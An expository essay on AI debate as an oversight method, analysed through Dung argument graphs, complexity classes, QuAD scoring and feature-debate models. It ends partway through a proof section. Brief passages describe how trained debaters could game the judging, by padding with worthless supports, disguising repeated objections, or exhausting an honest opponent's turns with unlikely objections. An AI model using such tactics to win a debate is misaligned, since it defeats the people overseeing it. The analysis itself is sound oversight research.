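# The computational complexity of evaluating arguments in AI debate

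## Background: AI debate, argument graphs and complexity classes

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who could never have found the answer can still tell which side has the better case. Whether this works depends a good deal on psychology and on how developers train the debaters, but it also depends on how much computation it takes to work out who has won. Two fields have tools for studying this mathematical part of the problem. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research, represents a dispute as a graph of arguments that attack one another. Computational complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input.

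### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the protocol. Both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge's instruction can be as plain as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate happens during training, and afterwards the system can give its answer without debating.

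In their running example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The four statements are labeled a (Alaska), b (Bali), c (the passport will not arrive in time) and d (expedited service exists).

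The exchange ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It should not end just because the judge feels certain, because the judge may have forgotten about passports after b, and may not know after c that expedited service exists.

The debate leaves out many points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all such points and counterpoints, which can be exponentially large, and one debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. This requires the agents to stick to their positions. If Alice had responded to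 Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their evidence is a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing them, the honest agent won 88.9% of games if the liar had to commit in advance to one false label, and 74.4% otherwise. The result is encouraging for letting opponents select the evidence, but it is weak support for debate in words, because a pixel cannot be false or rebut another pixel.

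### Argument graphs and their semantics

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way to represent a dispute mathematically. An argument graph (Dung's term is "argumentation framework") is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is the attack relation, with (x, y) ∈ R meaning that x attacks y. The arguments have no inner structure, so "Bali" and "your passport will not arrive in time" are just nodes, and only the attacks between them matter. Current research still uses this definition, for example in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) and *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026).

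A set S of arguments defends an argument x if, for every y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. A set is conflict-free if none of its members attacks a member of the set. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends each of its members. Roughly, an admissible set is a position that someone could hold without contradicting themselves or leaving an objection unanswered. The empty set is always admissible, so admissibility alone does little to determine which arguments to accept.

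A semantics is a rule that selects sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together, called extensions. Three of Dung's semantics matter most here.

- The *grounded extension* is the cautious one. Start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until nothing new comes in. Formally, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends; the grounded extension is the least fixed point of F. In a finite graph the sequence F(∅), F(F(∅)), and so on reaches it after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.
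- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every graph has at least one, and many graphs have several.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension at all. The smallest non-empty example is a single argument that attacks itself.

Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)*, give the two usual tests for accepting a single argument when a graph has several extensions. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under stable semantics, a graph may have no extension, in which case every argument is sceptically accepted because no extension leaves it out. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in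 Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, mention a variant that avoids this by also requiring that at least one extension exist.

### The holiday debate, worked twice

Choosing a winner from an argument graph requires a convention. The obvious one is that an agent wins if its answer is in the grounded extension.

Suppose first that each statement attacks only the one before it, so b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Nothing attacks d, so d is in the grounded extension. b is also in it, because d attacks its only attacker, c. a is not, because its attacker b is in the extension. The grounded extension is {b, d}, and Bali wins.

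Nobody can spend the same holiday in both Alaska and Bali. If a and b therefore attack each other, and the other two attacks stay the same, the grounded extension shrinks to {d}. It still contains d, but d does not attack a, so it cannot fully defend b. It does not attack b either, so a is also left out. The grounded extension therefore establishes that expedited passport service exists but does not settle where to go. There are two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}, and both are stable. Under preferred semantics, both destinations are credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted.

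It helps to follow the two versions statement by statement.

| Statements so far | One-way attack: grounded extension | Mutual attack: grounded extension | Mutual attack: preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| a, b | {b} | ∅ | {a} and {b} |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| a, b, c, d | {b, d} | {d} | {a, d} and {b, d} |

With two statements, the mutual version has the same structure as the Nixon diamond, a well-known puzzle that Dung also uses. Nixon is a Republican and so not a pacifist, but he is also a Quaker and so a pacifist. A cautious reasoner accepts neither conclusion. With three statements, the mutual version matches the mock quarrel that opens Dung's paper. A speaker from one of two warring countries says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. His opponent replies that the first speaker's government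 does not recognise his either. The first speaker then calls the opponent's government a terrorist one, which justifies his own side's refusal, breaks the tie and wins him the argument. In the holiday case, c breaks the tie in the same way, and d then defeats c and restores the deadlock.

The two versions differ because the mutual one contains a cycle. Dung proved that a graph with no infinite chain of attacks (for a finite graph, no cycle) has exactly one complete extension, which is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. This set is also grounded, preferred and stable, so the choice of semantics matters only in the mutual version.

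Both versions are defensible, and the choice between them can't be settled from the wording of the four statements. Irving and colleagues assume a judge who can rank any two destinations, and this judge ranks Bali higher. That supports a one-way arrow, with the judge's preference already built into the graph. Mutual attack records only that the two answers are incompatible, which is how Dvořák and Dunne treat a pair of arguments for a statement and its negation. The choice changes the result, since Bob wins with the one-way arrow but only draws with mutual attack.

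The one-way version has its own weakness. In a chain where every statement attacks only its predecessor, the final statement always stands, and so does every second one counting back from it, so whoever speaks last wins, however weak the remark. Dung wanted to formalise this principle, which he expressed with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". It would be useless as a rule for judging AI systems that can always find something more to say. The judge therefore has to decide, before the calculation begins, whether d really answers c and so should get its arrow.

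### Complexity classes

Four arguments form only sixteen possible sets, so a reader can test them all by hand. The number of sets doubles with each additional argument, reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 arguments. Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method can avoid this search, based on the method's worst-case performance as inputs grow.

A method is conventionally considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most about nᵏ steps on inputs of size n, for some fixed k. Dvořák and Dunne use sorting to show why this matters. Trying every ordering of 100 numbers can take 100! steps, a number with 158 digits. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order takes about 10,000 steps, a difference too large for faster hardware to make up.

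The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given argument belongs to the grounded extension, since the procedure above finishes in at most n rounds and each round takes polynomial time.

Logical formulas give the simplest examples for the harder classes. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true exactly when x and y differ.

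NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short witness that one can check in polynomial time, even if finding it is hard. The standard example is whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true. For the formula above, the answer is yes, and the witness is "x true, y false". Similarly, if the question is whether some admissible set in an argument graph contains a, any such set is a witness. In the mutual version of the holiday debate, {a, d} is one.

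coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has a short witness. An example is whether a formula is true under all truth values. This one is not, and "both true" proves it. Had the answer been yes, no comparably short proof would be available in general, as far as anyone knows.

Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy have two quantifiers in a row. A typical problem in the class Σ₂P is whether there is a value of x such that the formula holds for every value of y. The sample formula has no such x. A typical problem in Π₂P is whether for every x there is some y that makes the formula true. For the sample formula there is, since y can always take the opposite value. Checking two variables takes seconds, but with hundreds on each side, the obvious method is to go through every assignment to the first group and, for each one, search the assignments to the second. Theorists also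 describe this level using an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. Σ₂P contains exactly the problems that an NP-style procedure could decide if it could consult an oracle for NP problems.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In these problems, the number of alternations between quantifiers can grow with the length of the input. One example is deciding which player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns, because the question has the form "is there a move for me such that for every reply there is a move for me", and so on to the end of the game.

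A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are in this sense the hardest in their class. For example, deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies a formula is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so the claim that NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems have no fast method rests on a conjecture, though nearly all specialists believe it.

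If we replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, debates with more statements correspond to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A judge who answers alone can solve problems in P. If one agent offers evidence, the judge can solve problems in NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies to oppose it, the judge can solve problems in Σ₂P, where the answer is yes if Alice can say something that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob answers. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play in debates of polynomial length can solve every problem in PSPACE. They call these results only analogies, because they do not expect practical machine learning to play optimally across so large a class.

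### Three questions about a debate

"How hard is it to decide a debate?" can mean at least three things, with different inputs and different answers.

One question is whether an argument stands in a given graph. The input is the finished graph, an argument and a semantics, and nobody makes further moves. The two holiday calculations above are examples of this question.

Confusingly, formal argumentation also uses games to decide whether an argument is acceptable. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) describes a version in which a proponent puts forward an argument, the opponent may reply with any of its attackers, and the proponent must answer each reply with one attacker of that reply. If the proponent can always do so and every line of play ends, the argument belongs to the grounded extension. In the mutual version of the Bali example,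 the proponent can answer the passport objection c with d, which ends that line. But if the opponent plays Alaska, the proponent can only reply with Bali again, the opponent repeats Alaska, and the line never ends. Bali (b) is therefore not in the grounded extension. It does belong to a preferred extension, because the game for preferred extensions allows endless lines as long as the two sides never use the same argument. In both cases the players only follow arrows already in the graph, so the game is just another way of computing which arguments belong to the graph's extensions.

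Deciding who wins an AI debate when both sides play as well as possible is a different problem. The input is a question and a set of rules, and the agents choose which arguments to make. The limit on statements can change the result. In the one-way version, Bob wins with Bali if he has a fourth statement. If the debate stops after three, Alice has the last word with the passport objection, and Alaska wins. If Bob knew about this limit in advance, he would do better to open with Hawaii, where the objection does not apply. The transcript of the actual debate does not include that option, so no analysis of its four statements, under any semantics, can show whether Bob played well.

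The judge's work in deciding a single debate can be very light even where best play is very hard to compute. For example, a novice can tell who won a game of Go between two champions by counting the score. Irving and colleagues also give the example of finding the exact number of primes up to 2ⁿ. The best algorithm they cite takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is around 10¹⁵ for n = 100. In the debate version, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two half-counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number for primality.

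When the judge is human, proofs treat each such check as a call to an oracle and count the calls. The low count depends on the players, because Bob can point to the false half only if he knows which one it is. If he points to a half that Alice counted correctly, every check will favour her and she will win with a false total.

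## Can an AI debate be represented as an argument graph?

The holiday debate came with its arrows already drawn. In a real debate somebody has to draw them, and the translation goes roughly like this:

1. Each debater's answer becomes an argument.
2. Each later statement becomes an argument as well. A statement that makes two separate points should become two arguments, because the opponent may be able to rebut only one of them.
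3. For every pair of arguments, whoever builds the graph decides whether one rebuts the other and, if so, draws an arrow. Competing answers get either a one-way arrow or a mutual attack, as in the two versions of the Bali example.
4. A semantics takes the place of the judge. The simplest convention is still that a debater wins if their answer is in the grounded extension.

Most of the judgment goes into drawing the arrows, and a mistake there carries straight through to the verdict.

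An argument graph built from the transcript alone is small and includes only the arguments the debaters made. A graph of everything they could have said would be much larger, and the mathematics fits it much better. It would be close to the tree of points and counterpoints that Irving and colleagues describe, in which the transcript is a single path.

### Finite trees, where the translation is exact

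In the argument game introduced earlier, the players take turns attacking each other's last argument, and whoever has no reply loses. On a finite tree of attacks, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its proposer can force a win.

The proof works upwards from the leaves. Nothing attacks a leaf, so it is in the grounded extension, and its proposer wins at once because the opponent has no reply. For an argument x higher up, we assume the claim holds for every argument below it.

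- If some attacker y of x is in the extension, the opponent can play y and win. x is not in the extension, because a conflict-free set cannot contain both.
- If no attacker of x is in the extension, the opponent loses whichever one they play, since x's proposer always has a winning reply z. By assumption, each such z is in the extension. The extension therefore attacks every attacker of x, which means that it defends x and contains it.

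Database theorists study the same game under the name "win-move". *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) gives the single rule that solves it, win(X) :- move(X, Y), ¬win(Y). The player about to move from X wins if some move leads to a position Y from which the other player does not win. *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (2024) explains that reversing the arrows turns such a game into an argument graph. The reversal is needed because a player moves from an argument to its attacker, while an attack arrow points from the attacker to its target. The labels also switch, so X is defeated if the player who has to answer it can win.

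The theorem applies to the whole tree, and a transcript can easily give a different result. Suppose Alice can object to Bali with c, that the passport will not arrive in time, or with e, that a strike has grounded all flights there. Bob can answer c with d, the expedited service, but has no answer to e. With the one-way arrow from Bali to Alaska, the grounded extension of the tree is {a, d, e}, so Alaska wins. If Alice carelessly chooses c, however, the transcript is the same as before, with grounded extension {b, d}, and Bali wins. The proponent has to win every branch and the opponent only one, a difference that *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014) builds into its rules.

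This also makes the last-word rule seem more reasonable. If both debaters are strong and the debate ends because no reply exists, the last speaker deserves to win. The rule goes wrong when a debater misses an available reply, or when the limit on statements ends the debate before it reaches a leaf of the tree.

Cycles introduce draws, such as the endless exchange of "Alaska" and "Bali" in the mutual version of the holiday debate. An argument is still in the grounded extension exactly when its proposer can force a win, but when it is left out, the opponent may be able to force only a draw. *Games and Argumentation* (2023) matches the game's three outcomes to the three statuses an argument can have under grounded semantics: accepted, defeated and undecided. Stable semantics does not match the game this way. *Logica-TGD* (2025) notes that a game may have no stable model, one or several, and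 that possibly none of them agrees with the game's true solution.

### Checking a debate by software

Once a debate is represented as a game on a graph, software can try to prove claims about every way the debate could go. Jha and colleagues did this with model checking, a technique that engineers use to verify hardware and programs. They turned the game into a system of states, each recording whose turn it is, the last argument played and the attacks used so far. They wrote "the proponent has a winning strategy" as a logical formula. For the grounded game, the formula requires the proponent to have a strategy that, whatever the opponent does, eventually leads to a proponent argument that stays unanswered. They proved that the formula holds exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy in the original game.

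In tests on random graphs, the general-purpose model checker agreed with a dedicated argumentation solver but was far slower. With 20 arguments and relatively few attacks, it took 0.17 seconds on average. With 60, it took about ten minutes. With 80 arguments and many attacks, it did not finish within half an hour. The dedicated solver took less than a hundredth of a second at every size. The model checker spent most of its time listing reachable states, and there can be exponentially many of these because each state includes the set of attacks used so far. For preferred semantics, which needed a richer logic, the model checker ran out of memory at ten arguments.

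This is a poor way to find out whether an argument stands, but the same model can also be used to answer other questions about strategy, such as whether the proponent can refute any attack. It checks only the graph it is given, so it can't find objections that the graph omits.

### What the graph leaves out

In Dung's graphs, an unattacked argument is always accepted, even if the judge knows it is false. Suppose the judge knows that expedited passport service closed last year, but Alice fails to say so. Then d stands and Bob wins. The graph's builder could add the judge's knowledge as an extra argument that attacks d. If the judge only doubts d, a weighted graph works better, because each argument can start with a number for its initial plausibility.

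*Support.* Bob might add that a friend used the expedited service last month. This attacks nothing, so in Dung's graph it would be an isolated node with no effect on d. Bipolar graphs add a second kind of arrow for support, and ordinary debates seem to need it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used 22 annotated debates from DebatePedia, a website of arguments for and against various proposals. Supports made up 140 of the 260 links between arguments in those debates and 25 of the 80 in the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, and an attack-only graph would omit them all.

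The same data fits the tree theorem better. None of the graphs has a cycle, and no argument points to more than one other, so every graph is a tree or a group of separate trees. I would not expect every AI debate to have this structure, though, because these are human debates and some of the structure may come from how annotators paired the arguments.

*Strength.* "The flight is tiring" and "the airport is closed" would defeat Bali equally if each went unanswered. Weighted graphs can tell them apart.

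A judge might dismiss any one of three small objections to Bali but change their mind if two of them hold. Ordinary attacks can't express this directly, because a single successful attacker is enough to defeat an argument. Graphs with collective attacks can, because they let a set of arguments attack a target jointly, and the attack succeeds only if every argument in the set stands. For three objections, the builder draws a joint attack from each of the three pairs. The number of joint attacks grows quickly for larger majorities, and a rule that requires 11 of 21 objections needs 352,716 of them.

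Dung's graphs can imitate all this. In an acyclic graph, an argument stands exactly when none of its attackers stands. It therefore works like a NOR gate, and NOR gates are enough to build any logical circuit. To make p and q attack x jointly, let p attack a helper p′ and q attack a helper q′, let both helpers attack a third helper z, and let z attack x. Then z stands only if p and q both do. But nobody in the debate made the arguments p′, q′ or z, so although the graph gives the right verdict, it no longer depicts the debate accurately.

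To account for arguments that nobody has made yet, we can reason about a larger graph than the transcript's, possibly an infinite one. Jha and colleagues mention earlier work by Belardinelli, Grossi and Maudet (2015) in which each agent has a private, possibly infinite graph, and the agents build a public graph by exchanging arguments from their private ones. An AI debate is similar, with the transcript as the public part. However, if two debaters never run out of replies and each argument is attacked only by the next one, then no argument is unattacked, so the grounded extension is empty and the debate has no decision.

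Structured argumentation builds arguments from premises and rules instead of starting with finished arguments. One argument attacks another when its conclusion contradicts a premise or conclusion of the other, so nobody has to specify the attacks by hand. The premises and rules also determine which arguments were available but went unused. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni developed a version for conversations, in which the agents' utterances implicitly build debate trees, and proved a formal connection between these dialogues and argumentation semantics. For debates in ordinary language, the difficulty is then in writing down the premises and rules. I don't think a person could do that for a debate about immigration policy, for example, without leaving out a good deal.

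### Scoring arguments with QuAD

Quantitative Argumentation Debate semantics, or QuAD, handles support and strength together. Each argument x has a base weight θ(x) between 0 and 1, and QuAD turns this into a final score σ(x), also between 0 and 1. Sanayei and colleagues give the formula in terms of two intermediate values:

- A(x) = θ(x) × the product of (1 − σ(y)) over all attackers y of x
- S(x) = 1 − (1 − θ(x)) × the product of (1 − σ(z)) over all supporters z of x

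The score of x is A(x) if x has only attackers, S(x) if it has only supporters, and the average of A(x) and S(x) if it has both. If x has neither, it keeps its base weight.

Their worked example is a debate about the claim that random breath tests deter drunk driving (argument 1). Arguments 2 (an expert review), 5 (the tests reduce accidents) and 7 (they work better than alternatives) support argument 1. Argument 3, that countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drunk driving, attacks argument 1. Argument 4 supports argument 3, argument 6 attacks argument 5, and argument 8 attacks argument 7. All base weights are 0.5.

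| Argument | Incoming links | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | none | base weight | 0.5 |
| 3 | support from 4 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | attack from 6 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | attack from 8 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | attack from 3; support from 2, 5 and 7 | average of 0.125 and 0.8594 | 0.4922 |

For argument 1, A is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and S is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8594. The attack and the supports nearly cancel out. Without the supports, this would be an ordinary Dung graph in which nothing attacks argument 3, so argument 1 would be out.

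QuAD also lets the judge's knowledge affect the outcome of the holiday debate. With one-way attacks and all base weights at 0.5, Bali scores 0.375 and Alaska 0.3125, so Bob still wins. But if the judge doubts that expedited passport service exists and gives d a base weight of only 0.1, the passport objection rises to 0.45, Bali falls to 0.275, Alaska rises to 0.3625, and Alice wins. Bali wins if d's base weight is above one third and loses if it is below.

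QuAD requires a base weight for each argument, and Sanayei and colleagues used 0.5 throughout because their data contained no weights. A debater could also exploit the formula by adding worthless support. An argument with base weight 0.5 and one attacker of score 0.5 gets 0.25. If its owner adds a supporter with a score of zero, the argument has both an attacker and a supporter, so QuAD takes an average and the score rises to 0.375. A later variant called DF-QuAD, for "discontinuity-free", removes jumps of this kind.

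If a debater makes the same objection twice in different words and each version scores 0.5, QuAD halves the target's score twice. In Dung's graphs, the duplicate changes nothing. Any method that gives credit for the number of arguments needs a way to tell whether they are really different, and debaters trained to win will have a reason to disguise repeats. QuAD also works only on acyclic graphs, so it can't score the version in which Alaska and Bali attack each other.

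### A rival model with a world in it

All these graphs, with or without weights, describe how arguments relate to one another. None of them contains the fact of the matter. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed a model that does. A debate game in their sense goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a world w from a known distribution, and both debaters see w and the question.
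2. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
3. They take turns making arguments until a stopping rule ends the dialogue.
4. The judge performs one experiment, which reveals something about w.
5. The dialogue and the experiment determine the payoffs, which sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome.

A separate function measures how far the outcome is from the true answer. The debate is truth-promoting if optimal play always brings this error to zero. An argument graph has no counterpart to this test, because it contains no true answer to compare the winner with.

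To get results, Kovařík and Carey studied a toy version called a feature debate. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters answer a question about the value of some function f of those features. Each argument reveals the true value of one feature. They rule out lying on the grounds that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. After N arguments from each side, the judge works out the expected value of f given everything revealed, and the debater whose answer is closer gets the higher payoff.

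If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If f depends on N + 1 features, the debate may not be truth-promoting. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when N + 1 features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has time to reveal only N of them, and the liar reveals only irrelevant features. A judge who thinks each feature is very unlikely to equal 1 will still believe "no", and the error can be as large as the scale allows.

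Some feature debates look a lot like argument graphs. In one construction, a liar can reveal an unlikely problem that drops the judge's estimate to zero, and the honest debater must then use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix that restores it. The problem is an attack and the fix is a counterattack, like the passport objection and the expedited service. With enough such problems, the honest debater will run out of turns.

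Other feature debates work very differently from a Dung graph. If the features are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds on Bali start even, three arguments each double them, and one objection divides them by four. The odds end at 2 to 1 in favour of Bali. In a Dung graph, that one unanswered objection would defeat Bali regardless of the other three arguments. The order of speaking also doesn't matter in these feature debates, so speaking last gives no advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating sensitivity to order as a general warning sign, because a debate whose payoffs change a lot when the order is swapped is probably far from truth-promoting.

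### Are Dung's frameworks "less relevant"?

Kovařík and Carey say the extensive literature on Dung's frameworks "seems less relevant" to AI debate because it focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, "where it is possible to retract claims", and assumes that the debate language and argument structure are given. They wanted to study how arguments connect to an underlying model of the world.

The complaint about non-monotonic reasoning seems wrong to me. Reasoning is non-monotonic if new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, even if nobody retracts a claim. Nobody retracts claims in Dung's graphs. The passport objection, for example, stays in the graph after d defeats it, and only the verdict changes. Verdicts change in AI debate as well. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be 0. If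 the features turn out to be 1 each time, the judge confidently switches sides after every argument. In the one-way version of the holiday debate, the winner also changes with each statement.

The objection that argument graphs leave out the structure of arguments is much stronger. Dung's theory takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given, and it would give the same answer if every statement in the graph were false. Structured argumentation partly answers this objection by deriving the attacks, but it still takes the premises and rules as given. Whichever semantics is used, a proof that honest debaters tend to win needs further assumptions about how the attacks relate to the truth, for example that every false claim has a true objection that the opponent can find.

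Feature debate also assumes that the judge knows the correct probability distribution over worlds and updates on it perfectly, and that the debaters never lie. It has no high-level claims such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to further claims that the opponent can test. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to the success of debate, and say that studying them requires a model of how commitments relate to arguments, answers and one another. That sounds much like an argument graph. They suggest a Bayesian network instead, but note that these networks take a lot of computation and are difficult to obtain. They also recommend Prakken's 2006 paper on persuasion dialogues, which belongs to the study of formal argumentation.

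An argument graph is useful for working out what follows from the arguments the debaters have made, but determining whether a debate format favours the truth requires something like the worlds and errors in Kovařík and Carey's model.

### Argumentation theory in recent work on language models

Several researchers have applied argumentation theory to language models' debates or reasoning. Sanayei and colleagues describe two examples. Castagna and colleagues (2024) use an argumentation engine to guide a model's output. Freedman and colleagues (2025) build a graph from a model's own reasoning and score it with a weighted semantics, so that people can see why the model reached its conclusion. Sanayei and colleagues themselves use QuAD as a reference, comparing its rankings with those of language models that see only the text. These projects show that the translation is practical. They don't resolve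 Kovařík and Carey's complaint about truth, because a clear explanation of a verdict can still rest on false premises.

The master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026) studies multi-agent debate, in which several language models criticise one another's answers and revise their own. It traces the idea back to Dung and to two systems of structured argumentation, ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation, and concludes that this history makes truth-seeking in debate "a tractable computational problem with definable success states". But Dung defined success as surviving attack, and Pecher notes that acceptability in this sense does not depend on an argument's intrinsic truth. The thesis has to measure truth separately, by testing the models on questionnaires.

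Much of the field doesn't use argument graphs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) classifies multi-agent debates by who takes part, how they interact and how they reach agreement, but not by which arguments attack which. This classification may be enough for a system whose agents simply vote at the end. It is less helpful when a judge has to decide whether an objection was answered, because two debates with the same participants, rules and number of turns can have different attacks between arguments, and so different winners.

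## Proofs for fixed graphs: how hard it is to decide whether an argument stands

Once the graph is fixed, the computation needed to decide whether an argument stands depends mostly on the semantics. A laptop can handle graphs with millions of attacks under grounded semantics, but every known method for preferred semantics takes exponential time on some graphs.

### Computing the grounded extension

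The definition already gives a procedure, which is to apply F again and again for up to n rounds, where n is the number of arguments. Done literally, this means going over all the attacks in every round. Some bookkeeping avoids the repetition:

1. For each argument, count its attackers. Put every argument with a count of zero on a list.
2. Take an argument off the list and accept it. Mark everything it attacks as defeated.
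3. Whenever an argument becomes defeated, subtract one from the count of each argument it attacks. If a count reaches zero, put that argument on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The accepted arguments are the grounded extension.

An argument's count reaches zero exactly when accepted arguments have defeated all of its attackers, that is, when the accepted set defends the argument. The procedure follows each arrow at most once, so its running time is proportional to n + m, where m is the number of attacks. A graph with 100 arguments has at most 10,000 attacks, so the calculation is practically instantaneous.

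In the mutual version of the holiday debate, the counts start at 1 for Alaska (a), 2 for Bali (b), 1 for the passport objection (c) and 0 for the expedited service (d). Accepting d defeats c, which lowers b's count to 1. The list is now empty, so a and b remain undecided. In the one-way version, b's count starts at 1 and drops to 0 once c is defeated, so b is accepted and defeats a.

Dvořák (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Abstract Argumentation*, proved that deciding membership in the grounded extension is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every problem in P can be translated into it using only a logarithmic amount of memory. His proof encodes rules such as "if x and y, then z" in a graph. Each rule attacks the statement it concludes, and each statement attacks the rules that need it as a premise. A statement counts as derived when an accepted rule defeats it, and a rule is accepted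 once all its premises have been derived. Computing the grounded extension can therefore require a long chain of deductions, each depending on the last. Specialists think that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, so using many processors probably won't help much in the worst case.

### Six semantics compared

Semi-stable and stage semantics are designed for graphs that may have no stable extension. The range of a set consists of its members and everything they attack. A stable extension is a conflict-free set whose range is the whole graph. A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range is not properly contained in the range of any other admissible set. A stage extension is defined the same way, but with conflict-free sets instead of admissible ones.

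For example, suppose each of three witnesses calls the next one a liar, in a circle. This graph has no stable extension. The only semi-stable extension is the empty set, but there are three stage extensions, one for each witness. If a graph has a stable extension, all three semantics agree.

Most of the complexity results are older than AI debate. According to Dvořák's literature survey, the results for stable semantics and for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics follow from work by Dimopoulos and Torres (1996) on logic programs. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2002) settled sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, and Coste-Marquis and colleagues studied complete semantics. Dunne and Caminada showed that semi-stable acceptance is no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Dvořák proved that acceptance under both semi-stable and stage semantics is complete for that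 level.

| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance | Checking a proposed extension | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete | Dvořák |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete | polynomial time | Coste-Marquis and colleagues; Dvořák |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂P-complete | coNP-complete | Dimopoulos and Torres; Dunne and Bench-Capon |
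| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial time | Dimopoulos and Torres |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂P-complete | Π₂P-complete | coNP-complete | Dunne and Caminada; Dvořák |
| Stage | Σ₂P-complete | Π₂P-complete | coNP-complete | Dvořák |

Some of these cells describe the same problem. An argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete one. Credulous acceptance is also the same problem under complete and preferred semantics. Under both, an argument is accepted exactly when some admissible set contains it, because every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension and every preferred extension is complete.

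For stable semantics, sceptical acceptance is DP-complete when it also requires an extension to exist. Dvořák and Dunne define DP as the class of problems whose answer is yes when the answers to an NP question and a coNP question are both yes.

### Turning a formula into an argument graph

Credulous acceptance is NP-hard because an argument graph can imitate a logical formula. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* gives the standard translation, which works for any formula made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins variables or negated variables by "or". The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" has two clauses, C₁ and C₂. Its graph has seven arguments:

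- φ, which stands for the whole formula
- C₁ and C₂, one for each clause
- x, not x, y and not y

The graph has ten attacks. C₁ and C₂ both attack φ. The arguments x and not x attack each other, as do y and not y. Each of these four arguments also attacks the clause it would make true, so x and y attack C₁, and not x and not y attack C₂.

We can think of φ as a claim and its clauses as objections to it. C₁ is the objection that neither x nor y is true, which either x or y would answer. C₂ is the objection that x and y are both true.

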